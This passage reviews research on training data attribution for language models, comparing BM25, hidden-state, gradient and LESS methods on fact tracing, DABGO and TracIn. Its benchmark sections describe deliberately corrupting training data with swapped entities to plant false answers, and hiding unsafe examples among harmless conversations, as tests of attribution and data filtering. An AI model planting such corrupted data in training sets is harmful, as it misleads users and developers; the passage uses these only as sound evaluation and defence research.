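*Fact tracing* is the task of finding the training text that contains a fact stated by a language model. Scoring a method on this task takes less computation than retraining the model because the correct answers are known in advance. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues released FTRACE, a benchmark that pairs facts with the training sentences that support them.

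On this benchmark, gradient methods often lose to BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 285 facts and 6,708 training examples, 5,000 of which were irrelevant. It also removed the ten highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and checked how often it still gave the right answer.

In the table, *recall* is the share of supporting examples that appear in a method's top 50. A better method has higher recall, and removing the examples it selects should leave the model with fewer correct answers.

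| Model | Method | Recall | Correct after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | BM25 | 0.780 | 0.493 |
| | Hidden-state similarity | 0.120 | 0.573 |
| | LESS | 0.174 | 0.367 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BM25 | 0.858 | 0.357 |
| | Hidden-state similarity | 0.450 | 0.357 |
| | LESS | 0.165 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BM25 | 0.866 | 0.393 |
| | Hidden-state similarity | 0.370 | 0.400 |
| | LESS | 0.036 | 0.293 |

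LESS finds almost none of the supporting sentences for the largest model, yet removing the examples it selects does the most damage. Removing a supporting sentence changes little if the model already knew the fact from pretraining, and an example can affect the answer without containing the fact.

It is less clear whether LESS found the examples behind each particular fact. The examples it chose might have taught the model to complete this type of prompt, and removing them could have lowered accuracy on every fact. Jiao and colleagues don't report accuracy on unrelated facts, which would separate the two explanations. They also don't report removing random examples. They tested only answers the model had got right in all five attempts, so some would probably have changed after any retraining.

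A second test uses false facts to make word matching less useful. It takes 20 pairs of entities, such as Italy and Canada, and replaces one with the other in half of the relevant training examples. In one corrupted example, caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. If the trained model then predicts that the Italian confectioner Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, the method has to find the corrupted examples responsible.

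The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the share of false answers that remained after Jiao and colleagues removed ten examples per entity and retrained, so lower is better.

| Method | Recall | False answers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.313 | 0.273 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.625 | 0.202 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.226 | 0.325 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.626 | 0.010 |
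| LESS | 0.491 | 0.230 |

The gradient cosine does extremely well, while the dot product does worse than BM25. On the two smaller models, the cosine also beats the dot product on both measures, but by a smaller margin.

Jiao and colleagues say that retrieval and retraining agree in this version of the test. The two agree better here than on FTRACE, but hidden-state similarity leaves twenty times as many false answers as the gradient cosine, despite having the same recall. One method may rank the most important examples in its top ten while the other ranks them lower, which a count of the top 50 would not show.

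### Filtering and selecting data

DATE-LM also includes a test in which fewer than 100 unsafe examples are hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, ranked these examples better than LESS did. But Jiao and colleagues also removed each method's top 30 examples, retrained, and measured the attack success rate, which is how often harmful prompts drew an unsafe answer. LESS gave the lowest rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset, the rate was 22.7 percent after filtering with LESS and 27.3 percent with WildGuard.

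The margins are mostly a few percentage points, and the averages are over repeated answers, not repeated training runs. Still, the result fits the FTRACE table, since the method that best identifies the relevant examples isn't the one whose selected examples affect the model most.

LESS did much worse at recognising unsafe examples when the harmless data included refusals of harmful requests. Its score for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.627 to 0.372 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while WildGuard's fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The refusals answer the same kinds of prompt as the unsafe examples, which again suggests that gradients depend strongly on the style of an example.

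The results for choosing fine-tuning data are less encouraging. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on data they selected from Tulu 3, a large instruction collection, for three benchmarks.

| Selection | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Weighted hidden-state similarity | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |

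In a newer test, LESS did no better than random selection, although it beat random selection in every case in the original paper. The newer test used a different model and data pool, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results, but it shows that the benefit doesn't always carry over to a new setting. The three random selections differed by up to 1.5 points on MMLU, so small gains are hard to interpret.

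### Training on the answer instead

Most attribution methods estimate how a training example affects a generated text. One can also estimate how training on the generated text would affect the model's loss on each training example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DABGO, which takes ten steps that lower the loss on the generated text and, separately, ten steps that raise it. A training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two resulting models.

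For one small step of size ε, this is closely related to TracIn at the final checkpoint. If $\hat x$ is the generated text, x a training example and F a matrix that rescales the gradient, the difference before taking the absolute value is approximately

$$-2\varepsilon\,\nabla L(x)\cdot F^{-1}\nabla L(\hat x)$$

DABGO therefore keeps the size of a rescaled gradient dot product but discards its sign. In the one-parameter model at θ = 0.2, with a step of 0.01 and no rescaling, A and B both score 0.115, even though one helps the test prediction and the other hurts it.

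Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on two small GPT-2 models that they trained from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on Project Gutenberg books. They took one training step on each method's top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed, in either direction. This measure is an absolute version of the *tail-patch* score from the paper on TrackStar, a gradient method for pretraining data that Chang and colleagues introduced in 2024. The table shows the change in percent. Gecko is a text-embedding model.

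| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

DABGO does best for groups of ten, while TrackStar is barely better than random, though Berdoz and colleagues left out a part of TrackStar that adapts it to the query. The measure is very noisy on Gutenberg, where even one random example changes the probability by 43 percent.

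A tail-patch score measures the effect of training on an example once more, which is a single step of ideal TracIn taken at the final parameters. This can differ greatly from the effect of removing the example, so Berdoz and colleagues also removed between 20 and 100 top-ranked examples and retrained the Gutenberg model. The loss on the generated text rose most after they removed the examples that DABGO ranked highest. Retraining gives stronger evidence than tail-patch scores, but this test covered only four generated texts.

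### Do the methods agree with one another?

If several methods measure the same influence with different amounts of error, their rankings should broadly agree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods based on gradients, hidden states, text embeddings or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets each, and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 training documents per model.

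Methods of the same kind tended to represent the documents similarly, but their final rankings agreed only moderately. Agreement between methods of different kinds was low, and the correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. This pattern held across model families and sizes.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods were of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65 percent only when one compared shared words and the other compared text embeddings.

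They suggest that two methods can agree on such pairs but disagree on the overall ranking, and that this may explain why different methods often do equally well in applications. But Kendall's rank correlation depends only on the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order. If that share is p, the correlation is 2p − 1, so 75 percent agreement on random pairs means a correlation of 0.5.

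Predictability can be high even when the average correlation is near zero, because the predictor learns a separate weight for each test example and the weight can be negative. Two exactly opposite rankings have a correlation of −1, but each can be predicted perfectly from the other. If the relationship is positive for some test examples and negative for others, the correlations cancel in the average while the accuracies stay high. This could explain why plain gradients and influence functions had negligible correlation but high predictability. In that case, one method could replace the other only if the user knew which test examples needed the ranking reversed.

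The study measures how much the methods agree, not how accurately they predict retraining. Two methods can agree because they share an error, and a method that disagrees with all the others could still predict retraining best. But because agreement is low, a good result for one kind of method can't be taken as support for another.

### Where representer points have been tested

The retraining evidence on representer points comes mainly from small classifiers. In the deletion tests by Tsai and colleagues, representer points did worse than the other named methods but better than random deletion. Hammoudeh and Lowd found them worse than random removal. The newer comparisons by Sun, Wei, Jiao, Berdoz, and Schoenegger and Roth don't include them.

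Some of these comparisons include RDS and other hidden-state methods, which measure the similarity of last-layer features. This similarity is one of the two factors in a representer value, and these methods leave out the other, the weight α. RDS's average LDS of 0.039 therefore shows that feature similarity alone predicts retraining poorly in that setting, but it is weak evidence of how well the full representer value would predict it.

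A fair LDS test would compare representer values with the logits of retrained models, since the method divides the logits rather than the loss. The models would also need a penalty on the last layer, so that the refit doesn't add its own error. For a language model, one would have to choose which logits to explain, because each token of an answer has a logit for every entry in the vocabulary.

### The defence that TracIn measures something else

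TracIn divides the fall in loss during training among the training examples, and Pruthi and colleagues object to defining an example's influence by the effect of removing it. One can therefore argue that a low LDS is not a failure, since TracIn isn't meant to predict the results of retraining.

This is a good defence of the ideal score, whose shares add up exactly to the fall in loss whatever happens on retraining.

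This defence is weaker for TracInCP, the version that people use, because its scores don't add up to the fall in loss. Their value therefore depends on how well they rank examples for the user's purpose. A user who is deleting harmful data or choosing useful data wants to know what a retrained model would do. Pruthi and colleagues themselves corrected the labels that TracIn flagged, retrained, and reported the gain in accuracy.

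The further-training results also limit the defence. TracIn at the final checkpoint is meant to estimate something close to the effect of a short period of further training, yet the agreement was good for some tabular datasets but low for the image classifier and BERT. Those tests used only one checkpoint and, for these two models, 50 training examples, so they don't establish how well the full method would do. But they show that a poor match with retraining isn't always due to testing TracIn against something it wasn't meant to estimate.
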